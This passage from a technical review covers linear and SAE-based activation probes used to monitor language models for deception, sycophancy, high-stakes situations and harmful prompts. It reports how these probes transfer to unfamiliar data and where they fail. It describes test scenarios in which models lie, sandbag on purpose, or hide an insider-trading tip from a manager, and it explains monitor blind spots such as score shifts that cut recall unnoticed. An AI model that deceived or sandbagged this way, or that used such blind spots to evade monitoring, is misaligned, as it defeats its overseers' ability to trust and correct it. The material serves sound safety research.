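The best pooling rule depended on where the evidence appeared in the text. Signs of high stakes can appear anywhere in a conversation, and the three probes that used every token performed best. In the sycophancy data, the replies share a template and differ mainly in the last word, such as the name of a country. Averaging dilutes that difference, so last-token pooling worked best. The attention probe had learned to give more weight to tokens near the end, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the decisive word.

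The better estimator depended on the pooling rule. With the last token, difference of means did at least as well as logistic regression on all four test sets. With mean pooling, logistic regression did better on three of the four. A single token's activation contains a lot of information about that word, and logistic regression may rely on details that happen to predict the label in the training data. Averaging over many tokens removes some of this word-specific information.

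Several of the differences are less reliable than they look. AI Liar has only 54 examples, too few to rank the four probes that scored above 0.95. It is also an easy test, because each pair contains the same answer under two different instructions, as in the training data. In Roleplaying, the answers themselves differ, and no probe did well.

The sycophancy scores could also come largely from detecting whether the reply agrees with the user. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above every correction, but would do no better than chance at separating sycophantic replies from honest agreements. If honest agreements make up 29% of the negatives, as in the training data, its AUROC is $0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.5 = 0.855$. The best probe scored only slightly higher on arithmetic, at 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this shortcut. Comparing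 sycophantic replies only with honest agreements would show whether the probes rely on it.

Among probes for detecting high-stakes situations, choosing the one with the best score on held-out training data would have been a mistake. Attention pooling scored slightly higher than mean pooling on that data (0.996 against 0.993) but slightly lower on real chats, where its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 7%, down from 94%.

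McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 on the same real chats with a 70B model, compared with 0.755 in Bajwa and Poesio's study. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely reason. But they cite McKenzie and colleagues' average across datasets, which was 0.887 for an 8B model and 0.916 for the 70B one, so size probably explains only part of the gap. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training messages and chose their layer differently.

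### Which layer to read

Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC for a mean-pooled difference-of-means probe. Of the model's 32 layers, this was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. (The layers that work best for steering the model can be much earlier.)

The order makes sense if later layers hold information that the model first has to put together. The deception training data differ only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive, whereas recognising sycophancy requires the model to combine what the reply says with whether the user's claim is true. A linear probe can read that combination once a layer has computed it, but the two parts may still be separate in earlier layers. However, the choice of layer for deception was close to arbitrary, because every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, and such small differences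 on training data are weak evidence of which of these layers transfers best.

Other work also supports using a layer near the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose a slightly earlier one, layer 31 of 80. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports the best results at layer 20 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, layer 16 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), linear probes for detecting harmful prompts had an F1 about two percentage points lower at a moderately bad layer than at a better one. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 85.2% at layer 10 and 83.2% at layer 20. On Llama-3.2-3B, it was 84.6% at layer 12 and 82.8% at layer 20.

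With few labels, a search over layers can't detect small differences between them. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.9, the standard error with 20 positive and 20 negative test examples is about 0.05. Layers scored on the same examples share some of this error, but much of the best layer's lead in a 32-layer search will still be due to chance. A developer with fewer than a few hundred labels will do better by choosing a middle layer in advance. Reading all layers at once, as Wu and Wei's main probe does, avoids the choice but needs more labels.

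### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

An SAE probe is a classifier that uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the raw activation $x$. The SAE computes these features as

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $g$ sets all but a few entries to zero. Developers train the SAE on ordinary text without labels. Many of its features respond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms. If a handful of features capture the behaviour, the probe has far fewer weights to learn, which should help when labels are scarce. On the other hand, the encoding loses some of the information in $x$, and nothing guarantees that any feature matches the behaviour.

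The most thorough test so far is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. They range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The SAE probes work in three steps:

1. Encode the last token of each training text with an SAE that has about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the two classes.
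3. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero.

The team compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. To imitate a developer choosing among available methods, they trained all five, picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its test AUROC. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. Any change in test AUROC is what the SAE probes contribute. Selecting on validation scores avoided the inflated result they would have got by trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score.

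With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the conditions harder, expecting SAE probes to gain an advantage:

- Scarce data: 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- Class imbalance: 19 shares of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
- Label noise: wrong labels on up to 50% of the training examples. Noisy validation labels can't be trusted to pick the best method, so here the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

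SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any setting. This was true even with very few examples, when many methods had perfect validation scores and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The three results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

Eight shifted test sets, each with 300 examples, measured transfer. Three used translated text, three changed the spelling of historical names or replaced the people with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard language tests. Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than the SAE probe. In one task, a single feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French text. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was partly detecting English words rather than the concept. Removing features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant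 raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

These results are limited because the team used the same layer for all tasks and, in the main experiments, only the last token. Using one layer could hurt SAE probes more than ordinary dense probes, which can add up thousands of weak signals when a layer doesn't represent the concept cleanly. An SAE probe with 16 features can't do this.

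The team tested pooling on 60 of the tasks because Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a small advantage in 2024 for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all tokens. With this pooling, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could also use attention pooling, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

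### Evidence in favour of SAE features

The strongest evidence for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire's report on its own product. It describes probes that detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages by classifying individual tokens from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On real messages, SAE probes trained on synthetic text had higher recall than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real data.

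Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, its SAE had only 32,768 features, the task was to label single tokens, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B handles poorly. On English text alone, the SAE probe did not beat the raw-activation probe on data like the training set. The SAE probe used a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and the main raw-activation probe used boosted trees, so neither was linear. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the messages are private. Tillman and Mossing, working on GPT-4o, also found that SAE features worked better than raw activations.

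Results from one deployment don't outweigh results from 113 tasks, but the deployment is closer to a common situation than most of the tasks are. A developer who has to train on synthetic text, and whose model already has an SAE, has good reason to try an SAE probe. Training a new SAE for this purpose is hard to justify. A fair test would compare the SAE probe with an attention probe on raw activations, using real labelled examples.

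SAE features are also useful for inspecting a dataset. In one of the 113 tasks, telling human text from ChatGPT's, a feature for punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop. In three news tasks, a feature for text length scored about 0.99. In a grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the dataset's labels in 25% of cases. An ordinary probe also revealed the problems with full stops and grammar labels, but reading descriptions of the top features is a quick way to look for such problems.

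### More flexible classifiers

A linear probe adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a rule in which the meaning of one signal depends on another. Suppose one dimension is +1 when a claim is true and −1 when it is false, and a second is +1 when the assistant confirms the claim and −1 when it denies it. The assistant is right when the two have the same sign. The product of the two dimensions separates right answers from wrong ones, but no weighted sum of them does.

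Oldfield and colleagues add such products to a linear probe. Their classifier computes

$$S = b + w \cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot x)^k,$$

where $x$ is the mean-pooled activation. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The squared terms capture interactions between pairs of dimensions, and higher powers capture larger combinations. Training adds one power at a time and leaves the earlier terms fixed, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when a prompt is clearly harmless or clearly harmful.

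The training data comes from WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts, many of them written to trick a model. The validation prompts are a random fifth of the training set, and the test prompts are a separate set. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
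| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe gained at most 1.35 points on the test prompts. On Qwen3, it gained almost two points in validation but no meaningful amount on the test. Small neural networks of the same size did about as well as the polynomial probe. On the Gemma model, more flexible probes gained more for some types of harm, with up to 10% higher accuracy.

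More flexible classifiers did not transfer worse in these tests. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of user prompts, the polynomial probe on Gemma caught 82% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of non-toxic prompts. The linear probe caught 79% and wrongly flagged 12.5%.

The main drawback of flexible probes is that they need more data. On Gemma, the linear probe has 5,377 weights and the polynomial probe about 1.4 million. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, but they expect flexible probes to need stronger regularisation there. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where training sets had at most 1,024 examples, logistic regression was most often the best of the five ordinary methods. Flexible probes make more sense for projects with as many labels as Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse monitor.

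### A default and the signs that it is wrong

For a first probe with up to a few thousand labels, standardise the activations from one layer near the middle of the model, average them over the tokens where the behaviour can appear, and fit logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty. Fit a difference-of-means probe to the same activations for comparison. The following signs, measured on a kind of data left out of training, suggest that a different choice would do better:

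- The probe misses positive examples in which one or two tokens have very high scores. The average is diluting the evidence, so try attention pooling, or last-token pooling if the evidence always comes at the end.

- Adding the same neutral sentence to the end of every reply changes the ranking a lot. The probe is sensitive to format. Narrow the range of tokens it reads, or vary the format of the training data.

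- Difference of means clearly beats logistic regression. The fitted weights probably rely on quirks of the training set, so strengthen the penalty or use the simpler probe.

- A later layer does much better than the middle one. The label may depend on a relation between two parts of the conversation that the model combines only at that depth.

- A small neural network on the same activations does clearly better, and there are tens of thousands of labels. First check that the linear probe isn't just reading the wrong layer, since a later layer may already contain the combination that the network has learned.

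- The score falls sharply between synthetic and real text even after changes to the pooling rule and layer. If an SAE for the model already exists, this is the best case for trying its features.

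## Testing a probe on data unlike its training data

Testing a probe on a held-out slice of its training set can't show whether it detects the behaviour or only a correlate of it. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, yet none of the five scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying.

Probes for truth have the longest record of tests on unfamiliar data. Most of those tests used models from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the ways the probes failed are still useful for deciding how to test a probe.

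### Truth probes and the word "not"

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by substituting a value from another row of the source table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on the last token's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. This is a stricter test than holding out statements from the same topics.

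At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7B, where chance is 50%. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 69% for elements to 92% for cities. The same network trained on text representations from BERT reached 54%.

Nearly all the statements were plain affirmative sentences, so even the test on an unseen topic used mostly the same sentence form as the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA-30B and tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy over three layers.

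| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training on the other topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so most of the scores in the middle column are worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original classifiers had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself.

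The last column may slightly understate how much extra training data can help. The training set for that test also contained the un-negated versions of the test statements. A classifier that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to call its negation true as well.

### Why a score can fall below chance

A probe that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time, so 37% needs an explanation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that activations contain several features that can correlate with truth. One may be how closely two words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. The statement "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, and adding "not" makes it false without changing that association.

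A small example shows how this reverses a probe. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $a$ be 1 for associated words and −1 for unrelated ones, and suppose the activation is $(t, 2a)$. In plain statements, $a = t$, so the class means are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. A difference-of-means probe has the weights $(2, 4)$ and gives each statement the score

$$2t + 4 \cdot 2a = 2t + 8a.$$

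In negated statements, $a = -t$, so the score is $-6t$. Every false statement then scores higher than every true one, and the AUROC is 0. If the training set contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, $a$ averages to zero in both classes, so the weights become $(2, 0)$ and the probe ranks true statements above false ones, whether plain or negated.

An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the probe's direction still separates the two classes on the new data, but with the sign reversed. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would score 0.9 if its weights were multiplied by −1. This shows that the model represents something relevant, but reversing the sign wouldn't fix the monitor. The probe would then fail on the original kind of data, and on an even mix of the two kinds the AUROC would be near 0.5 either way. Small test sets can also produce low scores by chance. With 50 examples of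 each class, the standard error for a probe with no signal is about 0.06, so 0.42 is unremarkable, while 0.2 is a clear reversal.

Marks and Tegmark tested these ideas on Llama-2 models with datasets built from fixed templates, such as statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. The probability that the 70B model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, to test how well a probe could identify true statements from probability alone. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict.

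Probes trained on actual truth labels transferred much better, at least on the larger models. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Including both kinds of comparison mattered because, on the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two kinds. On the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. The directions also depended on the layer. In the 13B model, those for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then roughly perpendicular, and aligned in later layers, so a probe trained on one kind of statement can get the other kind backwards at one layer and right at another.

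Later results are mixed. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 response to the problem with negations, reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on altered versions of the same statements and concludes that the models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a model can mislead people without stating anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models do this reliably.

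### Transfer between 18 datasets

Results from a few hand-picked pairs of datasets can be unrepresentative. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, Wagner (2024) therefore tested probes on every pairing of 18 datasets from three earlier papers, using Llama-2-13b-chat. The datasets include film reviews, news topics, science questions and Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. Wagner trained about 1,500 linear probes, one for each combination of 18 training sets, 8 fitting methods and 10 layers. Each probe was trained on 400 questions and tested on up to 2,000 questions from every dataset.

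Wagner divided each probe's accuracy on a dataset by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 of 40 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy on average. The top result, 92.8%, came from a difference-of-means probe at layer 21 trained on questions about the category of an encyclopedia entry.

These percentages look better than they are because they include the accuracy a probe would get by guessing. If the best possible accuracy on a two-way question is 95%, random guessing recovers 53% of it. A probe that recovers 80% is 76% accurate, which is only 58% of the way from chance to the best possible accuracy. The 92.8% figure also comes from searching over all the probes, using validation questions from the datasets they were tested on. A developer who doesn't know what the new data will look like could not run that search.

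The pattern of successes and failures is more informative than the best score. The datasets fell into three clusters, one for each paper they came from. Questions from the same paper share a prompt format, and in one paper every prompt ends with the same added phrase about plausibility. So some of the apparent transfer between topics was probably transfer between datasets with the same format.

Wagner also found that linear discriminant analysis did better than difference of means on data like the training set but worse on the other datasets, and Marks reported the same in a reply. Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for how much each dimension varies in the training data, much as Owen's formula for logistic regression does. This correction can make the probe perform worse when the new data vary differently.

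### Questions harder than the training questions

People may most need a probe for questions whose answers they can't check, but they can't label those questions to train it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this situation. They fine-tuned eight base models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B, on each of 12 sets of questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". For example, when an addition prompt contains "Bob", the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so it calls "37 + 48 = 95" true.

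The main experiment has three steps:

1. Rank the questions by difficulty. For addition, the measure is the size of the smaller number. The easiest quarter counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.
2. Train a probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, using the correct answers as labels.
3. Test it on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, again scoring it against the correct answers.

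In the training data, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could be detecting either. The Bob contexts separate the two, as do the conversations with rivals in Jayabahu's game with a secret bit.

The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to each question, reached an average AUROC of 0.79. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on the correct answers to hard questions in Alice contexts, and the floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues report that the best method covered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the question covered 68%, and difference of means covered 69%.

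The choice of layer had a large effect. The outputs of probes on middle layers mostly matched the truth, while those of probes on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. Probes that scored equally well on the training distribution differed widely on the hard questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore take the earliest layer that gets at least 95% of the best layer's gain over 0.5. If the best layer scores 0.98, they take the earliest layer that scores at least 0.956.

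A model that errs whenever it reads a certain name is artificial, and the way it was trained affects the result. The best method covered 76% of the gap on models fine-tuned with a technique that changes few weights, but 69% on models where training could change every weight. A model that had learned to give wrong answers through long training might be even harder to probe.

### Building a transfer table

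A developer can run the same kind of test on any behaviour, starting with a list of the ways real use may differ from the training data.

| Shift | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Topic | Leave out one subject, such as medicine |
| Format | Train on single messages, test on conversations with tool calls |
| Length | Train on short texts, test on the longest tenth |
| Language | Leave out one language, including any mixed-language texts |
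| Difficulty | Train on cases that people label quickly, test on those that need an expert |
| Source of the responses | Train on another model's replies, test on the monitored model's own |

The next step is to sort the data into families, grouping together everything that shares a template, a generating model or an original dataset. Each family should be used only for training or only for testing. As Wagner's clusters show, if a probe is trained on one dataset from a paper and tested on another from the same paper, the test measures a much smaller shift than the datasets' topics suggest.

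The developer should choose the layer, pooling rule and penalty using only the training families. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* does this for its altered statements, choosing each layer on the original versions. If the developer uses the test families to pick a layer, the score no longer predicts how the probe will do on an unseen family. The developer should also keep one family unused until everything else is final.

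The next step is to train a probe on each family and test it on all the others. Each target family also needs a probe trained on all the other families and a ceiling computed by cross-validation. Here is what the result might look like for three families, using invented numbers, with the share recovered in brackets.

| Trained on | Short questions | Long documents | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
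| Short questions | ceiling 0.98 | 0.70 (44%) | 0.31 (−45%) |
| Long documents | 0.88 (79%) | ceiling 0.95 | 0.62 (29%) |
| Agent logs | 0.75 (52%) | 0.66 (36%) | ceiling 0.92 |
| Both other families | 0.90 (83%) | 0.79 (64%) | 0.58 (19%) |

The share recovered puts chance at 0% and the ceiling at 100%:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{transfer} - 0.5}{\text{ceiling} - 0.5}.$$

The probe trained on short questions has an AUROC of 0.70 on long documents, where the ceiling is 0.95. Chance is 0.50, so the probe achieves $0.20/0.45$, or 44%, of the possible improvement over chance. Dividing 0.70 by 0.95 would give 74% and make a mediocre probe look fairly good, because it would include the 0.50 that random guessing achieves.

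The bottom row is the best estimate of how a probe trained on everything will do on an unfamiliar family. In this example, the probe would be usable on short questions and nearly useless on agent logs. The −45% cell is a reversal, which explains why adding short questions to the long documents lowers the score on agent logs from 0.62 to 0.58. An average over the whole table would hide these differences, and the same happens with real data. With 590 generated training examples, Checkervarty's high-stakes probes averaged 0.93, but scored 0.98 on medical transcriptions and 0.82 on agents that call tools.

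The share is meaningless when the ceiling is low or close to the floor. In Mallen and colleagues' test on capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so dividing by the gap of 0.04 gave shares between −93% and −843%. Researchers should always report the AUROC next to the share, and leave the share out if the ceiling is below about 0.65. A low ceiling is itself a finding, because it may mean that the labels are unreliable or that the model does not represent the behaviour in a way a linear probe can read.

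The ceiling can also be too low because the target has few labelled examples. Checkervarty's ceiling for harmful replies was still rising at the largest available training set. The ceiling comes out too high if near-copies of an example fall into different cross-validation folds, so both halves of a contrast pair, and all examples that share a prompt, have to stay in the same fold.

### Controls

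A high score in the table does not show what the probe detects, so it helps to run a text-only classifier on the same training and test sets. If a classifier using word counts transfers from short questions to agent logs as well as the probe does, the activations add nothing in that case.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang proposed these "control tasks" in 2019 for probes of grammar. Each word gets a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can only succeed by remembering words. For statements about cities, a developer could give each city a random label. If a probe trained on these labels can predict them for new statements about the same cities, the original probe's held-out score may also come partly from recognising cities.

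Azaria and Mitchell used a simpler version. Their network fitted 86.4% of the true training labels but only 62.5% of randomly shuffled ones, which suggests that it was not just memorising. This comparison doesn't work for a typical linear probe, which has more weights than training examples and can fit either set of labels perfectly. A researcher can instead retrain such a probe about 100 times, shuffling the training labels each time, and score each result on the new family. The scores should average about 0.5, but they can vary widely, as the scores of the random directions did on Anthropic's sleeper agent. Mallen and colleagues also found that random directions with reasonable transfer were fairly common after they used the easy questions to choose each direction's sign. The probe trained on the true labels should beat at least 95 of the 100 shuffled versions.

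A good score is easier to trust when both replies in a test pair follow the same prompt, because a probe that responds only to the topic scores exactly 0.5 on such pairs. With 590 training examples, probes averaged 0.93 to 0.97 on the three of Checkervarty's harmful-reply test sets that use shared prompts, and 0.74 on the fourth, whose harmful and harmless replies follow different prompts. Shared prompts therefore don't necessarily make a test harder.

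### Checking the threshold

A probe's AUROC can stay high on new data while a fixed threshold stops working. Azaria and Mitchell saw this when they tested their classifier on 245 factual statements that OPT-6.7b had generated. The classifier labelled about 70% of them true, but only 49% were. With the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy at layer 28 was 64%. They then used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold, 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

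For a monitor of rare behaviour, even a small shift is expensive. Take the earlier example of a million conversations with 100 positives, half of which the monitor catches at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and on new data all of them move up or down by the same amount. The AUROC stays at 0.95 throughout, but the alarms change a great deal:

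| Shift in all scores (standard deviations) | False positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 16% | 16 | 440 |
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50 | 10,000 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 69% | 69 | 34,000 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 84% | 84 | 92,000 |

Reviewers soon notice an upward shift in scores because they get more alarms than they can check. A downward shift is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The monitor raises fewer alarms and a larger share of them are correct, but it misses 84 of the 100 positives.

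Checking the false positive rate takes almost no labelling when the behaviour is this rare. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations contains about one positive, so a developer can treat the whole sample as negative and set the threshold so that 100 conversations score above it. The resulting rate is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. Counting the alarms separately by language, length and product is useful because a 1% average can consist of 0.2% on short chats and 8% on long agent runs. Recall, the share of positives the monitor catches, is harder to check because it requires confirmed positives from the new data.

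## How deception probes transfer

Published tests of deception probes have given very different results. One team's probes ranked deceptive replies above honest ones almost perfectly in scenarios very different from the training data. In a later experiment with replies from some of the same scenarios, probes on smaller models ranked most deceptive replies below the honest ones. The tests used different models, training data and settings, and other studies help show which of these differences mattered.

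### Near-perfect transfer on Llama-3.3-70B

The best-known positive result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained logistic regression probes on layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tried two main training sets. One contained instructed pairs, in which the same true statement follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other contained simple role-play scenarios, in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

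They then tested the probes on replies that Llama wrote itself in three kinds of setting:

- **Insider trading.** Llama plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In a second version, Llama has already hidden the tip, and the manager asks it to confirm that it had none.
- **Sandbagging.** A prompt tells Llama to underperform deliberately on some tasks and to behave normally on others.
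- **Roleplaying.** Llama is in a simple scenario that gives it a chance to lie.

The probe trained on instructed pairs had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on these tests, which differed greatly from the simple factual statements it was trained on. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

The recall figures come from an easier comparison than the AUROCs. AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest replies from the same dataset, whereas the recall threshold was set on chat unrelated to deception. A probe that reacts to elaborate scenarios about traders and secret tests would score those scenarios above ordinary chat even if it did not detect deception. In practice, a monitor would have to separate a dishonest trading report from thousands of honest ones, and its false positive rate on those could be well above 1%.

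Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. Some errors came from the way it combined token scores, and it had picked up features that only correlate with deception. They considered its performance too weak for a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues report that follow-up work found such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, so the probes may partly detect the difference between factual and creative writing.

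### Impostors in a social game

The Apollo tests often use prompts that request or strongly encourage deception. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of the same name, so that the models would work out for themselves how to deceive. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote out two impostors, who try to kill them without being caught. The models received only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive. GPT-4o-mini then graded every move for lying and deception.

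The probes used activations from the last ten tokens at layer 20 of 40 in Phi-4, an open model from 2024. Probes trained on instructed pairs from outside the game had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that the AUROC of such probes for deception stayed above 0.95 even when they scored only a player's statement, without the reasoning before it.

The deception score is less impressive than it looks because the label almost coincides with the player's role. An impostor's instructions include the goal of eliminating crewmates, and the model carries that information forward to every later token. A probe that only detected who was an impostor would score very well. Crewmates almost never lie, so even the score for lying comes largely from comparing impostors with crewmates. A better test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's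 true statements. The probe scores for individual tokens also rose on harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

The same probes failed on TruthfulQA, where they had to separate correct from incorrect answers written by the dataset's creators, not by Phi-4. To find out why, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave Phi-4 the beginnings of some incorrect answers and let it continue, and it often returned to the truth. One answer claimed that crossed eyes will get stuck, but Phi-4 completed the sentence by saying that they will get tired and sore. Phi-4 apparently had no deceptive intent for the probes to detect when it processed the false text.

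### Thirty transfers on smaller models

An experiment from August 2026 tested every transfer between three of Apollo's datasets. The experimenter first recalculated Apollo's nine published AUROCs from the released scores and got exactly the same values. The new tests used five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model processed replies written by the 70B model. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from the same relative depth as Apollo's layer 22, averaged over the reply.

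For each model, the experimenter trained one probe per dataset and tested it on the other two, which gives six transfers per model and 30 in total. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 transfers, where chance is 0.5. Probes trained on roleplaying did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so sampling error can't explain why these AUROCs are below chance.

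Even where the direction wasn't consistently reversed, there was hardly any useful transfer on average. The five reversed transfers average 0.21, and the other 25 average only about 0.52.

The sandbagging data are also a questionable test. Even on the 1B model, a probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on held-out examples. Such a small model is unlikely to represent the deceptive intent of a 70B model that well. The probe more likely relies on a shortcut, such as the link between a question's source and its label mentioned in the earlier comparison of pooling rules.

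### Which differences explain the gap

Model size explains some of the gap. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues report that probes for deceptive arguments performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and were 70% to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that four lie detectors, including Apollo's probe, all did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

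But model size can't explain the reversed scores. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on Apollo's roleplaying scenarios and tested it on sandbagging. They got an AUROC of 0.606 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.157 on the same model in the August experiment.

The layer may account for part of this difference. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found to transfer best between datasets, while the August experiment used a layer at about 28% of the model's depth. The choice of tokens can matter as much. In the earlier comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, averaging over only the last four tokens removed the reversal for this same transfer, so the reversal is weak evidence about how the model represents deception.

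The labelled examples differed too. Yoo and Skapars had 59 honest and 172 deceptive roleplaying replies, after dropping 140 that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous. The August experiment had 84 honest and 203 deceptive ones. With so few honest replies, results are unstable even within one dataset. In the August experiment, a single split of the roleplaying data gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the random seed.

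The most important difference between the August experiment and Apollo's is the training data. Apollo's best-known probe was trained on pairs with identical words, while the August probes were trained on datasets in which honest and deceptive replies also differ in wording and content. A probe trained on such datasets can pick up any of those differences, so the August experiment doesn't contradict Apollo's finding about instructed pairs on a 70B model.

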